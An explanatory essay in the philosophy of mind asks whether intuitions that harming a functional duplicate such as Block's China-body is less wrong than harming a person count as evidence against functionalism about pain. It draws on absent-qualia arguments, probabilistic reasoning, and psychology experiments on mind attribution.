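# Using intuitions about harming a functional duplicate as evidence of whether it feels pain

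## What is a functional duplicate, and why doubt that it feels pain?

A functional duplicate of a person is a system with the same functional organisation as that person. Its parts affect one another and respond to what happens to the body in the same pattern as the parts of the person's brain, but they might be silicon chips, telephone exchanges or people with radios. Philosophers of mind imagine such systems to test functionalism, the view that a state counts as pain because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states. If functionalism is true, a functional duplicate of a person in pain is also in pain.

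Many people find it hard to believe that the stranger duplicates feel pain. They may imagine someone hurting such a duplicate and judge that this would not be nearly as wrong as hurting a person. Some then treat this harm judgement as evidence that the duplicate feels nothing, and therefore that pain involves more than functional organisation. This inference builds on a 1970s argument that did not involve morality.

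### Functionalism and the Coke machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified functionalist account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, where no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity presumably plays this role. If something else played it in a Martian or an android, that being would also be in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

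Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It takes nickels and dimes and has two internal states, S1 and S2.

| | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nickel goes in | Nothing comes out; the machine goes to S2 | A Coke comes out; the machine goes to S1 |
| A dime goes in | A Coke comes out; the machine stays in S1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; the machine goes to S1 |

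The table completely describes how the machine works without specifying what S1 and S2 physically are. They could be positions of a gear or charges in a circuit, as long as they connect in the right way with the coins, the Cokes and each other. On a very crude functionalism, S1 would be the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. Block points out that no functionalist believes a Coke machine desires anything. But some have made the analogous claim about people. They hold that a far larger table of this kind, a "machine table", describes you, and that each of your mental states is one of the states in it.

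Block's other illustration is a toy theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the sound "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To turn this theory into a definition, the functionalist replaces the mental words "pain" and "worry" with variables, keeps the words for inputs and outputs, and asserts that states with these relations exist:

*x* is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and *x* is in F₁.

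The right-hand side of the definition no longer contains any mental words. This makes the method attractive, but it also makes the definition true of things that feel nothing. An engineer could easily build a device that satisfies it with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two suitably connected states. As Speaks (2018) notes in *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia*, the obvious reply is that the real causal role of pain is much more complicated than this. Functionalists are committed only to the claim that the definition is correct for some psychological theory, presumably a very rich one.

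*Functional pain* is a state that plays the causal role of pain, whether or not anyone feels it. *Felt pain* is pain as a conscious experience. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experiences "qualia", and they say that a state or creature has "phenomenal consciousness" if there is something it is like to be in that state or to be that creature. By the standard of the toy theory, the device has functional pain, but almost nobody would credit it with felt pain. Some real patients may have felt pain without functional pain. Block cites reports that people who have had frontal lobotomies typically still have pains but no longer mind them, and often have little or no desire to avoid the stimulus. Functionalists hold that a good enough theory of pain's causal role would leave no difference between functional and felt pain.

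### Behavioural, functional and physical duplicates

A behavioural duplicate of a person gives the same output as the person would for any series of inputs, but its internal organisation may be quite different. A functional duplicate matches the person's internal organisation as well. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a functional organisation by the number of components, the possible states of each component, and the rules for how each component's next state and the system's output depend on the inputs and the present states of all the components. Two systems share a functional organisation if both can be divided into parts that fit the same specification. Chalmers also requires duplicates to be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a person's sleeping twin would count as a duplicate of the person awake. A physical duplicate matches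 the person particle for particle, so it is also a functional and behavioural duplicate.

Each kind of duplicate tests a different theory. A behavioural duplicate without pain would refute behaviourism, the view that being in pain is just being disposed to act in certain ways under certain stimulation. It would not count against functionalism, which also requires the right internal states. A functional duplicate without pain would count against functionalism, but not against the view that pain is a particular kind of brain activity. A physical duplicate with no experience at all, the usual philosophical "zombie", would count against both views.

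Even a physical duplicate of a person may not share all of that person's mental states. Block imagines a newly made cell-for-cell copy of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah. The copy cannot remember a bar mitzvah because it never had one. Functionalism is therefore best read as a theory of mental states that depend only on what happens inside the person. Block treats pain as one of these states, so he does not attribute any lack of pain in a duplicate to its missing history.

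### The little men and the China-body

The tape-recorder device fails because its organisation is too simple. Block's main cases avoid this problem because the system has all of a person's functional organisation.

In the earlier of the two, the body looks like yours from the outside, but the head is hollow. The neurons from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights on the wall of the cavity, and a set of buttons connects to the neurons that move the muscles. A group of little men lives in the cavity, where a bulletin board holds a card with a letter on it. The letter shows which state of your machine table the system is in. Suppose the card reads G and input light 17 goes on. The man whose only job is to respond to that combination presses output button 191 and replaces the card with one that reads M. Every other entry in the table has its own man. None of the men needs much intelligence,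 and most are idle most of the time, but together they carry out the table that describes you.

In Block's next example, the China-body, the people of China replace the little men. The Chinese government, converted to functionalism, agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio that connects them to the right other citizens and to the artificial body. Satellites visible from all over the country display the letters that were previously on the bulletin board. The population thus serves as the body's external brain.

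Block argues that the system could match a person's functional organisation even if it ran for only an hour. That organisation includes how the person would respond to a week of boredom, but a machine table is a list of conditionals: if the system were in this state and received that input, it would do such and such. All of them can be true of a system that exists for only an instant. Block also answers the objection that a nation with radios would be far too slow. He says we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and their slowness would not show that they had no minds. A further objection is that a flood on the Yangtze would wreck the system but would not bother you. Block replies that the flood is not an input to the China-body, just as a bomb in a computer is not an input to its program.

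The size of the population is a harder problem. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's calculation that an adequate machine table for a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people. Nobody can comprehend a crowd that large, and the Churchlands doubt that intuitions about a billion people carry over to it. This objection is weaker against Block's case itself, because he needs the case only to be possible in principle. But it still applies to the intuition, because a reader who pictures a billion people is not picturing a system that could implement a mind's machine table.

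Later writers often change Block's set-up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, citizens telephone one another in the pattern in which neurons fire, so that the nation copies the brain cell by cell. In Block's text, each person carries out one entry in a machine table. He mentions a neuron-by-neuron version only in a note, where he says that intuition "seems to founder" on it. The two versions match a person at different levels of detail, and a reported judgement about "the China case" could be about either.

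The idea of building a thinker out of people is older than Block's article. In Dneprov's short story *The Game* (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a Moscow stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for hours without knowing why. The next day their professor reveals that they were acting as the parts of a Soviet computer and translated a Portuguese sentence, though none of them knows Portuguese. He concludes that machines do not think. A student objects that nobody supposes single neurons have thoughts either, but the professor brushes him aside. The story is about thinking and never mentions pain.

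The philosopher Lawrence Davis gave a talk about pain at MIT in 1974. According to Daniel Dennett's summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Davis described a system, perhaps a giant robot, that uses telephone lines and offices full of people to meet a functionalist theory's conditions for pain. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the staff carry out the right routines, even if they are bored. The paper seems to have circulated only in typescript, and *Functionalism and the Absent Qualia Argument* (Elugardo 1983) lists it as a mimeograph titled "Functional Definitions and How It Feels to be in Pain". Block credits the basic idea of his own example to Hilary Putnam. In 1967 Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, but he also stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can have parts that separately possess the kind of organisation that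 makes for pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain. Block rejects the stipulation as ad hoc.

### The absent qualia argument

Block's name for the argument he draws from these cases is the Absent Qualia Argument. Applied to pain, it has these steps:

1. If functionalism is true, being in pain is the same thing as being in a certain functional state, S.
2. The China-body can be in S. If the person it matches would be in pain for that hour, the China-body is in S for that hour.
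3. So if functionalism is true, the China-body is in pain.
4. There is prima facie doubt that there is anything it is like to be the China-body.
5. If there is nothing it is like to be the China-body, it is not in pain, even when it is in S.
6. So there is prima facie doubt that pain is S.

The argument does not prove that the China-body feels nothing, and the doubt in its conclusion is no stronger than the doubt in step 4. If pain and S are the same state, as step 1 has it, then S cannot possibly occur without pain, so Block's argument does not depend on anyone being able to build the China-body. Step 5 assumes that "pain" means felt pain. Most functionalists would accept that but dispute step 4, since they think feeling pain is just being in S.

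Sydney Shoemaker argued that a functional duplicate without qualia is impossible. He reasoned that if one could exist, none of us could be sure of having qualia ourselves, and that nobody can accept such scepticism. Block disputes this.

Chalmers takes a position in between. He allows that a duplicate without experience may be logically possible, which would be enough to refute the claim that pain and S are identical, but he argues that the laws of nature rule it out. Suppose a silicon duplicate of you would feel nothing. Now replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Your experience would either vanish with a single replacement, which would require a strange kind of law, or fade gradually. If it fades, some being along the way has only the mildest twinge where you have a throbbing headache, yet says everything about the headache that you would say. This being is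 rational and conscious but wrong about nearly everything it feels. Chalmers grants that this is not a contradiction, but he finds it so implausible that he concludes that any duplicate that matches you in fine enough detail would feel what you feel, including the China-body. His argument does not refute step 6, but it removes most of the step's practical interest.

Block does not put much weight on the bare intuition either. He calls such appeals "notoriously fallible" and recalls that people once found it intuitive that the earth does not move. He argues instead from the burden of proof, holding that we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. He thinks functionalism is such a doctrine, but he admits that a good explanation of why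 the China-body only *seems* mindless would undo the argument.

How well functionalism withstands these doubts also depends on the version. Some functionalists take the causal role of pain from common-sense platitudes, such as that people in pain tend to cry out. Block calls this view "Functionalism", with a capital F. Others, whom he calls Psychofunctionalists, rely on scientific psychology to discover the role, so their theory can include unconscious processes and nerve signals that common sense leaves out. A system may therefore be a duplicate by the common-sense standard but process information very differently from a human. Block sees no reason to attribute any mental states to such a system just because someone designed it to match us.

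By contrast, Block accepts that a duplicate by the scientific standard, of which every true psychological theory of you is also true, gives us good reason to grant it beliefs and desires. He still doubts that it has qualia, because he doubts that psychology covers them. Experiments that relate the strength of a stimulus to the strength of a sensation would give the same results on a duplicate with no sensations at all. Scientific functionalism also has a separate problem, which is that it would deny pain to Martians who behaved much as we do, read our novels and enjoyed our films, if their underlying psychology differed from ours. So a judgement about the China-body counts more directly against common-sense functionalism than against scientific functionalism, and anyone who wants to use it against both has to say how closely the duplicate matches a person.

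The doubt here is about experience. Block asks whether there is anything it is like to be the China-body, not whether it would be wrong to hurt it. He mentions the screams and winces of his little-men robots only to ask what explains them.

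## How could a judgement about harm show whether the duplicate feels pain?

The argument from harm starts with a moral judgement and draws a conclusion about experience from it. People usually reason in the opposite order, first deciding whether a creature feels pain and then how to treat it. In the debate over fish that Gough (2024) describes in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, both sides agree that fish have a state that makes them avoid damage and even give something up to reach painkillers. They also agree that we should treat fish differently if they feel this state, but disagree about whether they do.

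An inference can be sound even when it runs in this reversed order. A doctor infers an infection from a fever, although the infection causes the fever. Chalmers makes a similar point about welfare in *Sentience and Moral Status*. He finds that his intuitions about which beings matter morally are often his best guide to which beings have lives that can go well or badly, even if having such a life is what makes a being matter.

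No philosopher appears to have published the argument from harm in full. Cutter (2017), in *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness*, also argues from morality to metaphysics, but he starts from the moral significance of consciousness. The nearest informal version is in Elliott's *The China Brain & artificial sentience*, a course page on AI ethics. Elliott imagines a program that simulates a human and has a "pain register" running from 0 to 10. He writes that nobody cares if we stick an artificial pin in the simulated human and the register goes up to 8. But his reason is that she is not real and no one is getting hurt, so he reasons in the usual order, inferring that the act is not wrong because it causes no pain.

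### The argument step by step

Reconstructed, the argument runs:

1. Hurting the duplicate is not comparably wrong to hurting a person.
2. If the duplicate felt pain as we do, hurting it would be comparably wrong.
3. So the duplicate does not feel pain as we do.
4. The duplicate has functional pain.
5. So felt pain is not the same thing as functional pain.

The argument is valid, so if steps 1, 2 and 4 are true, step 5 must be true. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 because harming the duplicate would be comparably wrong if it felt pain like ours, and harming it is not comparably wrong. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 because, as in Block's argument, a state cannot occur without itself.

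Step 3 would still be true if the duplicate felt a mild twinge where a person would be in agony, so it does not imply that the duplicate feels nothing. A mild twinge would still count against functionalism, which predicts agony, but Block has in mind a complete absence of experience.

In step 1, the harm judgement, "hurting" has to mean doing to the body what would cause a person pain, such as holding a flame to its hand. If it meant causing felt pain, step 1 would presuppose that the duplicate feels pain, which step 3 denies. The duplicate should also be compared with a person whose burn hurts for a while and leaves no trace, because Block's China-body runs for only an hour. It would not go through weeks of healing or later fear fire, so burning it might be less bad than burning most people even if it felt exactly the same pain. The judgement must also leave out any harm to the billion people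 working the radios, because that is not harm to the duplicate.

Some people would reject step 1 on principle. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you cannot tell from the inside which one you are. A silicon copy of you would draw the same conclusions about itself as you do about yourself, so it seems to deserve equal weight. But a defender of step 1 can reply that a copy that feels nothing has no inside perspective from which to tell which one it is. The principle would then cover only duplicates that we already know to be conscious.

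The linking premise is the moral claim that the serious wrongness of hurting something depends on its felt pain. The argument needs only half of this premise, Step 2, which is the claim that pain like ours would be *enough* to make hurting the duplicate comparably wrong, whatever it is made of. Step 2 needs its own defence, and not everyone accepts that facts about consciousness matter in this way. *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient*, for example, argues that if physicalism is true, it makes no ethical difference who is right about whether conventional computer hardware can be conscious.

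The argument also assumes that there is a fact about whether the duplicate feels pain. *Does illusionism kill sentientism?*, a blog post, questions this from the standpoint of illusionism, the view that phenomenal states seem to exist but do not. Suppose you fix the meaning of "pain" by pointing to your own burns and cuts. Each of these involved both a functional state and a physical state, and you cannot tell by introspection which one you were pointing to. The post concludes that if someone "tortured" a robot with your functional organisation, there would be no fact about whether it was in pain. It adds that, if torture is bad because it feels bad, there would also be no fact about whether this was bad. Anyone who is sure that hurting the robot would be less wrong than hurting a human has to reject that conclusion.

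Step 4 is true by construction if the duplicate matches a person at the level of detail the functionalist's theory requires and is in the state that corresponds to the person's pain.

### Why "not comparably wrong" is enough

The argument can allow that hurting the duplicate is somewhat wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the felt pain alone would make it. Suppose that, on an invented scale, burning a person's hand has a wrongness of 100, with 60 coming from the felt pain and 40 from such things as the insult and the damage to the body. (Wrongness may not really add up so neatly.) Rating the wrongness of burning the duplicate at 70 doesn't support the argument, because the duplicate might feel all of the pain and lack only some of the rest. A rating of 20 does support it, because the full pain alone would have contributed 60. So "comparably wrong" has to mean at least some level of wrongness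 that the pain alone would reach, and it has to mean the same in steps 1 and 2.

A score of zero would also support the argument, but it is much harder to believe. Burning a screaming body for fun may be cruel even if the body feels nothing, and the body may also matter a little for its own sake. Chalmers distinguishes full moral status, which a being has if it matters as much and in the same way as an ordinary human, from partial moral status, which it has if it matters for its own sake to any extent. He notes that on one common view trees have partial moral status without being conscious. If they do, then presumably a zombie can have it too.

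Chalmers's reactions to a series of runaway-trolley cases give much firmer support to the weaker claim, that an unfeeling duplicate counts for less than a conscious being. He judges strongly that we should save one conscious human over one zombie, and he still favours the human over five zombies, though less strongly. But his intuitions are quite unclear when the choice is between a single conscious chicken and a whole planet of humanoid zombies. These cases stipulate that the zombies lack consciousness, so they cannot show that any particular duplicate lacks it. They do suggest that many people could comfortably accept the weaker claim even if they would hesitate to say that an unfeeling duplicate counts for nothing.

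Chalmers says that in practice he would kill the chicken to save a thousand zombies. He leans towards thinking that zombies do not matter, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save them. Someone might refuse to burn the China-body for the same reason and still make the harm judgement, because Step 1 is about how wrong the burning is given what the body actually feels, not how reckless it would be to take the chance.

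### What would explain the judgement?

Few people are certain of step 1, and a convinced functionalist can argue in reverse that because the duplicate feels pain, hurting it is comparably wrong. A more modest version of the argument is to treat the harm judgement as evidence and look for the best explanation of it.

One thing to explain is the supposed moral fact that hurting the duplicate is less wrong than hurting a person. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes a "Difference Test", under which anyone who gives one kind of entity more moral consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. A person and a functional duplicate are made of different materials, but many people would regard that as no more relevant in itself than skin colour. If the duplicate feels no pain, that would be a relevant difference, and it would explain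 the supposed moral fact well.

But a functionalist does not accept that there is any such moral fact. Both sides can accept that many people judge that there is one, and that judgement has many more possible explanations. Readers may be reacting to the body's strange construction or to the image of a billion busy strangers, and some may already believe that machines feel nothing.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block reasons similarly about the little-men robots. He argues that the best explanation of their screams and winces is that someone designed them to mimic ours, not that the robots are in pain, so the screams are no evidence of pain. By the same standard, if the strangeness of the story is enough to produce the harm judgement, that judgement is no evidence that pain is absent. Block also warns that an inference to the best explanation needs at least one minimally adequate candidate,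 since the best of a bad lot may still be false. The absence of pain can adequately explain people's judgement only if it can somehow affect that judgement.

### How far should the judgement move anyone?

Probability makes this requirement exact. Write J for the fact that someone makes the harm judgement. Then:

odds of no pain, given J = odds of no pain before × (probability of J if there is no pain ÷ probability of J if there is pain)

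Suppose you begin with even odds that the duplicate feels pain. Imagine 100 cases in which it feels no pain and 100 in which it does, with people making the harm judgement in 80 of the painless cases and 20 of the painful ones. Of those 100 judgements, 80 are about a painless duplicate, so the judgement raises the probability of no pain from 50% to 80%. If people would instead make it in 70 of the painful cases, 80 of the 150 judgements are about a painless duplicate, and the probability rises only to about 53%. If they would make it equally often either way, the probability stays at 50%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who is fairly confident of functionalism and begins with a 10% probability of no pain. All the figures are invented.

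| Chance of the judgement if there is no pain | Chance of the judgement if there is pain | Probability of no pain, starting from 50% | Probability of no pain, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 31% |
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 11% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

So the judgement is strong evidence that the duplicate feels nothing only if people would be much more likely to make it in that case than if the duplicate felt pain. Statements of the ordinary, non-moral argument often omit this condition. For example, the essay *China brain* argues that because a conscious China-brain is counterintuitive and we have no independent reason to believe in one, we should assign "high credence" to its not being conscious. To move from even odds to 90% confidence that the system is not conscious, someone needs an intuition that is nine times as likely if the system is not conscious as if it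 is.

Agreement between people can strengthen the evidence, but only if their judgements are independent. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of judging that it is wrong to harm the duplicate if it feels pain, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Two independent judgements that it is wrong would then raise even odds that the duplicate feels pain to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If both people are reacting to the same odd feature of the story, the second judgement adds very little evidence.

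A judgement about harming a functional duplicate is evidence of whether it feels pain only if people would be more likely to make that judgement in one case than in the other. It is hard to see why the two chances should differ. A smoke alarm is good evidence of fire because smoke reaches it, but nobody has met a functional duplicate, and meeting one would not help, because it would scream and plead in the same way whether or not it felt anything. If the judgement does depend on whether a duplicate would feel pain, this must be because people who think carefully about pain and wrongness tend to get these cases right without observing anything, as they can with simple arithmetic. Someone who doubts that people have this ability should think the two chances are close. And if a person judges that burning the duplicate is not so bad only because they already assume that it feels nothing, the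 judgement gives them no further support for that assumption.

### The mirror argument

Suppose that the China-body, with its hand in the flame, begs its tormentor to stop, and that someone judges this to be as bad as burning a person. An argument of the same shape now leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. Hurting the duplicate is comparably wrong to hurting a person.
2. Hurting it would be comparably wrong *only if* it felt pain as we do.
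3. So the duplicate feels pain as we do.

This argument is also valid. It would show that this duplicate is not a counterexample to functionalism, but it would not prove functionalism, because some other duplicate might still feel nothing.

Gough suspects that a thought like this lies behind one of the best-known arguments for multiple realisation. Putnam imagined a Martian whose insides are nothing like ours but who behaves exactly as if it were in pain, and he held that we should say it *is* in pain. Gough thinks this argument appeals to us partly because it would clearly be wrong to ignore the Martian's apparent pain. The mirror argument may be more convincing here than for the China-body, since nobody designed the Martian to mimic us and its cries need some other explanation. But someone who trusts the cries for that reason could infer pain from them directly, without any moral premise.

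A moral reason to treat a machine as conscious is not evidence about what it feels. For example, *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds* discusses the proposal that, when in doubt, we should count robots as conscious to avoid discriminating between soft bodies and hard ones. This may be a good policy, although the paper objects that it would make the category of conscious beings too broad to be meaningful.

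One can consistently accept the argument from harm and reject its mirror, because they use different halves of the linking premise. The argument from harm requires felt pain to be sufficient for comparable wrongness, and the mirror argument requires it to be necessary. Many people would deny that it is necessary. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Computer consciousness and ethics* describes a computer mind that is aware of itself and has desires but has no experiences, and says that bringing about something this mind dislikes "seems bad as well". Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, urges philosophers to take seriously the view that moral considerability rests on functional properties, with consciousness perhaps sufficient for moral value but not necessary. On that view the mirror argument fails, because hurting the duplicate could be gravely wrong even if it felt nothing. But the argument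 from harm's premise that hurting the duplicate is much less wrong than hurting a person would probably be false too, since the duplicate has all of a person's functional properties.

Gough's own theory also treats the two directions differently. He holds that moral status partly determines which beings are conscious, so that nothing without moral status is conscious. But he thinks some things have moral status without being conscious, such as people in comas and perhaps rainforests. On his theory, we can therefore infer from something's lack of moral status that it feels nothing, but we can't infer from its having moral status that it feels something. Defenders of the argument from harm cannot simply use the first inference, because they claim only that hurting the duplicate is less wrong, which leaves it with some moral status.

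The two arguments are harder to keep apart when the judgements serve as evidence. If people are more likely to judge that burning the duplicate "would not be so bad" when it feels no pain, then not making that judgement is evidence of pain. Suppose the chance of making it is 80% if there is no pain and 20% if there is. Someone who starts at even odds and finds that they do not make the judgement should lower their probability of no pain to 20%. If the chances are 80% and 70%, they should lower it to 40%, a bigger change than the 3-point rise if they had made the judgement. Anyone who counts "this would not be so bad" as evidence that the duplicate feels nothing should normally count "this would be terrible" as evidence that it feels something. In principle, all the evidence of pain could instead come from people with no opinion, who also do not make the first judgement, but that would be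 a strange pattern.

One person can have both reactions. After describing the pain register, Elliott imagines that computers take over the work of the roughly 86 billion neurons in the brain of a friend, Sam. Elliott says that we may not stick a pin in the new Sam, because Sam feels the same pain as before, but also that we may, because Sam's pain is now only a number in a register. If the program is much simpler than Sam, a functionalist can use that to explain why the two seem so different, but this explanation fails if the program has Sam's full functional organisation. Both run on silicon, so they would then differ mainly in their wiring and history. Anyone who wants to trust both reactions has to explain why a difference in wiring or history should determine whether the pin hurts.

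## Is the moral judgement independent evidence, or does it assume an answer about pain?

Elliott sees nothing wrong with the pin because he already believes the simulated woman feels nothing. If people who make the harm judgement about the China-body reason the same way, they cannot cite that judgement as evidence that the body feels nothing. The circularity objection is that they would be supporting an opinion about pain with a consequence of that opinion.

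### Counting one belief twice

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of people would believe the duplicate feels nothing if that were true, and 50% would believe it even if the duplicate felt pain. Suppose too that people base their moral judgement entirely on this belief. The harm judgement is made by 90% of those who think the duplicate feels nothing and 10% of everyone else. These two rates are the same whether or not the duplicate actually feels pain. The table starts from even odds that it does.

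| What you learn about someone | Chance if there is no pain | Chance if there is pain | Probability of no pain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| They believe the duplicate feels nothing | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| They make the harm judgement | 66% | 50% | 57% |
| They make the harm judgement, and you already knew they had the belief | 90% | 90% | still 58% |

The judgement alone is slightly weaker evidence than the belief, because it is an imperfect sign of the belief. Once you know about the belief, the judgement adds no further evidence. Someone who treated the two as separate evidence would multiply them together and reach 65%, nearly doubling the effect without any new information. People considering their own harm judgement are usually in the position of the last row, because they know what they think about the duplicate's pain.

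The objection does not apply to someone who makes the moral judgement first. If the burning strikes a person as minor, and they conclude from this that the body feels nothing, then their belief about pain adds no evidence beyond the judgement. The judgement and the belief could also share a cause, such as a sense that the whole set-up is bizarre. Neither would then assume the other, but they still would not be two independent pieces of evidence. Whether the judgement is independent evidence therefore depends largely on how people arrive at it and on what they can learn through moral thinking.

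### What moral intuition can detect

You can work out by moral reflection that demolishing a building would be wrong if an innocent person were inside, but not whether an innocent person is inside. Harrison (2015), in *A Moral Argument for Substance Dualism*, builds an account of moral intuition around this difference.

Harrison treats intuitions as appearances, not beliefs. An act can seem wrong to someone who does not believe it is, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. He thinks intuitions give us fairly reliable insight into necessary truths, which could not have been otherwise. For example, we know by intuition that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, without looking for counterexamples. He says virtually all moral realists consider moral truths necessary.

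He compares moral intuition to a crackly phone line to an ethical help desk. The operators know what is necessarily true, including which non-moral facts make an act wrong, but they know contingent facts, which could have been otherwise, only from what the caller tells them. Some operators are badly trained and the line is often poor, but a clear answer that other callers also get is still significant evidence. On this picture, an imaginary case is as good as a real one, other things being equal, because the operators rely on the caller's description in both. This supports trying to learn from the imaginary case of the China-body.

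Suppose a billion people with radios control a body by carrying out the functional organisation of a person whose hand is in a flame. We would judge burning the body gravely wrong if we were told that it feels agony, and much less wrong if we were told that it feels nothing. Neither judgement is evidence about whether the body feels pain, because each depends on what we were told.

The relevant call is one in which you describe the body's organisation without saying whether it feels anything. The operator can answer only if the organisation alone settles whether there is pain. Otherwise, the operator should ask you whether the body feels anything. A real person consulting their intuition may not notice this question and may rely on the answer they already assume, which makes the reasoning circular again.

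Harrison's own argument, which concludes that minds are not physical, avoids this gap. His caller reports having conscious experiences and asks only whether he would still matter without a body. In the China-body case, consciousness is what the caller does not know about.

### Is it a contingent fact that this organisation suffices for pain?

Chalmers thinks the laws of nature ensure that a close enough functional duplicate feels what you feel, but that those laws could have been different. If he is right, we can't use moral intuition to tell whether a duplicate in our world feels pain without first assuming what the laws are, which is what the two sides disagree about. Our judgement about harming the China-body would then be no evidence that it feels nothing.

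Harrison considers in a footnote that intuition might also reveal contingent truths. But the truths he has in mind are about reasons, for example that a thirsty person has a reason to drink from a cup of water. Even if that truth were contingent, nobody could tell by intuition whether the cup had water in it.

The argument from harm does better if the question has a necessary answer. Functionalism is a theory of what pain *is*, so if it is true, it could not have been false. If pain is instead a particular kind of brain activity, then a duplicate without that activity could not be in pain. Either way, the operators might know the answer. We can also have evidence for a necessary truth. For example, a good mathematician's opinion is evidence about whether a very large number is prime, even though the answer is necessary.

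Even an operator's hesitation could count against functionalism. If functionalism were true and the operators knew it, they would need only a description of the organisation to say at once that burning the body is gravely wrong. But many people want to ask whether it feels anything. Harrison reasons similarly about bodies. If conscious experiences had to belong to physical objects, he would expect "unclear, wavering, confused replies" when we imagine ourselves without a body, but he thinks we get clear ones.

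The operators may be hesitating out of ignorance. Harrison accepts that many necessary truths may lie beyond intuition, just as there are colours we cannot see. On the usual philosophical view, water is necessarily H₂O. But someone in 1700 with excellent moral judgement would not have known whether it was wrong to withhold H₂O from a thirsty traveller until a chemist told them that it was water. If scientific functionalism is true, we may be in the same position about pain, since psychologists would have to discover which causal role makes a state pain. A reader who is unmoved by the China-body's machine table might have failed to recognise that it describes agony.

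Common-sense functionalism is more vulnerable to this intuition because it relies on common knowledge about pain, so careful reflection should be able to connect the functional role with pain. Suppose thoughtful people hear that the body is in a state that is caused by injury, makes it cry out, and is one it desperately wants to escape. If they still see no reason to think that burning it is gravely wrong, that is some evidence against this version. But people who picture radios and satellites may not have thought about the state under that description.

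### Empathy and the phenomenal stance

The worry so far has been that people derive their moral judgement from a prior view about pain. Some psychologists and philosophers think people often derive the view about pain from the moral judgement instead, or that both come from a single emotional response.

Dennett distinguished three "stances" we can take towards a thing. We can treat it as matter that obeys physical laws, as a designed object whose parts have functions, or as an agent with beliefs and aims. In 2006 Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack added a fourth, the *phenomenal stance*, in which we treat something as a subject of experience. As Gough explains their theory, this requires "instinctive empathy" as well as the ability to list the creature's experiences. Such empathy includes involuntary bodily arousal, so that seeing another's distress is normally distressing. Someone who cannot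 understand what it is to feel sad cannot, in this full sense, regard anything else as sad.

Robbins and Jack argue that this capacity is distinct in the brain from the capacities behind the physical and intentional stances, and that information passes poorly between them. They think this is mainly why consciousness seems so hard to explain scientifically. Jack and his co-authors likewise argue that popular conceptions of the "hard problem" are best explained as a cognitive illusion, a by-product of a specialised system for thinking about phenomenal states.

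If they are right, a reader who sees no pain in the China-body may never have considered whether it is in pain. A story about a billion radios encourages the reader to think about a mechanism, and empathy may never begin. Without empathy, the body could seem numb and the burning minor. The harm judgement would then not rest on a prior belief about pain, so the simplest form of the circularity objection would fail. But the same lack of empathy would cause both the judgement and the belief, and we would have no reason to expect that lack to be more common when the duplicate feels nothing.

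The theory is open to question. Gough doubts whether Robbins and Jack's experiments measure what philosophers mean by phenomenal consciousness. Someone can also judge with little or no empathy that a stranger under anaesthesia will wake up in pain, and people might judge duplicates in the same way.

### The harm-made mind

There is more direct evidence that moral reactions can affect how much of a mind people attribute to something. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) suggest that we understand every moral wrong in terms of two roles, an agent who intends the act and a patient who suffers from it. When an apparent wrong has an obvious agent but no obvious patient, we may fill the second role by attributing feelings to the victim. Later researchers call this "dyadic completion".

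*The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), by Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner, reports four experiments in which people attributed more mind to an unconscious victim when someone harmed it intentionally. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the stories participants read. Ann is a patient in a permanent vegetative state who, they are told, cannot feel pain. Her nurse either looks after her properly or unplugs her food supply every night, hoping to collect money that a relative has promised the nurse for Ann's death. George is a complex social robot whose caretaker either treats him well or stabs his sensors with a scalpel. A third victim is a corpse that a mortician violates.

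People who read the harmful version attributed more mind to Ann, George and the corpse than people who read the harmless one did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, they credited the victims with more capacity for pain, emotion, hunger, self-control and planning. Ward suggests that people sense something wrong is happening, "so someone must be there to receive that wrong".

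Ward and his co-authors call this an intuitive cognitive error, which is hard to dispute in Ann's case because the story says that she cannot feel pain. George is a robot, and whether he can feel pain does not depend on whether his caretaker stabs him, so at least one group of readers must be misjudging him. But we cannot tell which group from the difference between their judgements alone.

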